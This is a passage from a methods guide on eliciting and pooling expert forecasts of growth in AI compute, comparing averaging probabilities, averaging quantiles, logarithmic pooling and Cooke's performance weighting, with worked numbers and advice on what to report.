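where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Her 10% quantile is 8×, her median 56× and her 90% quantile 160×, which correspond to 1.5×, 2.2× and 2.8× a year. The fit isn't perfect. It puts the one-in-ten points for an upward break at about 110× and 560×, where she said 120× and 600×. She should see the final curve and confirm that she recognises it as her own view.

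### Combining the panel

Suppose the panel has only two members. One expects a slowdown, with a median of 8×, and the other expects continuation, with a median of 98×. Both distributions are lognormal with a spread of 0.5. There are four common ways to combine them:

- **Averaging probabilities** takes the mean of the two experts' chances for every outcome.
- **Averaging quantiles** takes the mean of their 10% quantiles, of their medians and so on, here on a logarithmic scale.
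- **Logarithmic pooling** multiplies the two probability curves, takes the square root, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 100%.
- **Performance weighting** averages probabilities but gives more weight to the expert with better test scores. The example assumes 80% for the expert who expects continuation.

| Method | Median | Below 10× | 20× to 40× | Above 98× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 28× | 34% | 3% | 25% |
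| Averaging quantiles | 28× | 2% | 51% | 1% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 28× | 2% | 51% | 1% |
| Performance weighting | 84× | 13% | 4% | 40% |

Each expert puts the chance of 20× to 40× growth below 4%, but averaging their quantiles raises it to 51% and puts the peak at 28×. Averaging also nearly eliminates the slowdown that one expert thinks most likely. Logarithmic pooling produces the same curve here because the experts' distributions have equal spreads. In general, logarithmic pooling favours outcomes that no expert has ruled out, so one expert can nearly eliminate a scenario by giving it almost no probability.

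Averaging probabilities keeps both peaks. Its median is also 28×, which is a good reason not to report the median alone.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the difference with variances. For two experts, the variance of the averaged probabilities is

(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4

where μ and σ are each expert's mean and standard deviation, here on the logarithmic scale. The second term measures their disagreement. Averaging quantiles drops that term entirely, so the result is equally narrow whether the experts agree or are a factor of 100 apart. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.35 with averaged probabilities and 0.5 with averaged quantiles.

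Cooke also checked the methods against 49 elicitation studies that included questions with known answers. A standard statistical test rejected the calibration of averaged quantiles in 28 of them, compared with 2 for averaged probabilities. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* argues for averaging quantiles, because the result has the same mean as averaged probabilities and is always sharper, and finds support in professional forecasts of growth and inflation. Those forecasters mostly share a view of the economy and differ in details. Averaging probabilities is safer when experts disagree about which of two futures to expect, as they do on compute.

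For a single event, such as a downward break, logarithmic pooling means averaging the logarithms of the odds. If one expert says 1% and another 10%, this gives 3.2%, whereas the plain average is 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average when there is no way to tell which expert to trust. The choice often makes little difference. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. The plain average of these is 14%, and averaging the log odds gives 13%.

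The organiser should pool the experts' whole distributions rather than their separate answers to each question. An expert who gives a downward break a 60% chance has much more to say about what happens after one than an expert who gives it 10%. Averaging the whole distributions correctly gives the first expert's answer to question 4 six times the weight of the second's, while averaging those answers directly would weight them equally.

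Single-number forecasts are a poor substitute for distributions. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' point forecasts contain so many extreme errors that their average may not stabilize as more forecasts are added.

### The dispute over performance weights

Cooke's classical model scores each expert on test questions from the same field, usually about ten. Experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four ranges that should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their distributions are, and experts with very low accuracy can get zero weight.

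With ten questions, an expert who has one outcome below the 5% quantile, one above the 95% quantile and four in each middle range scores 0.83. If one more outcome lands above the 95% quantile, the score falls to 0.31, so a single question can more than halve an expert's influence. An expert with five of ten outcomes outside the 5% to 95% range, as is typical of untrained people, scores 0.014. If their ranges are equally narrow, the expert who scores 0.83 gets about 60 times the weight of the expert who scores 0.014.

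Performance weights had the best combined score in 40 of Cooke's 49 studies, but the same questions set the weights and judged the result, which favours the weighted average. Researchers have since tried to correct for this by setting weights on some questions and testing them on the rest. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, Cooke's own account in *Resources*, reports that such a test on 62 studies favoured weighting.

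Critics doubt that ten questions can identify expertise. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, a 2015 paper, argues that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit because valid measures of expertise are so hard to construct. The data give the critics some support. Equal weights failed the statistical test of calibration in 2 of the 49 studies and performance weights in 3, so the two were about equally well calibrated. The advantage of performance weights was mostly their narrower distributions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared the medians of combined distributions with a plain average of experts' medians. Equal weights brought a 46% improvement over that average and performance weights 65%, so most of the gain came from asking experts for distributions.

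Recent test questions about AI chips, spending and power nearly all reflect the same boom, so experts who expect fast growth would score highest. Weighting experts by these scores would carry that optimism into a forecast that has to consider whether the boom will end. Equal weights therefore seem the better default for compute, with performance weights as a second calculation. If the two results are close, the choice of weights doesn't matter for that panel.

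### Signs of failure and what to report

The answers can reveal some problems. If most of the panel gives 98×, people have copied the briefing. An expert who forecasts about the same growth after a downward break as without one has probably not understood the scenarios. If the second-round answers converge but the written reasons don't change, people have deferred to someone. The reasons can also show that two experts were forecasting different things, such as the largest training run and total chip sales. The organiser then has to clarify the question and ask it again.

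Even experienced organisers can have problems with question wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented an expert panel's views on the speed of AI progress. One question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge that progress, but the Institute first reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. It corrected the report after readers pointed out the difference. A trial run with two or three people who explain their answers aloud would catch many such problems.

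Along with the pooled curve, readers should get every expert's distribution from both rounds, without names but with each person's field and any financial interest in AI companies. They should also get the briefing, the exact questions, the scores on the practice questions, the number of people who declined or dropped out, and the main reasons behind the lowest and highest forecasts. The report should show the chance of each break and the results under at least one other pooling method next to the quantiles.

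Reporting how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement is also useful. In the two-expert example, disagreement accounts for 1.57 of the total variance of 1.82, or 86%. A grid operator can see from this that finding out which expert is right about lenders would narrow the forecast far more than asking either of them for a more careful range.
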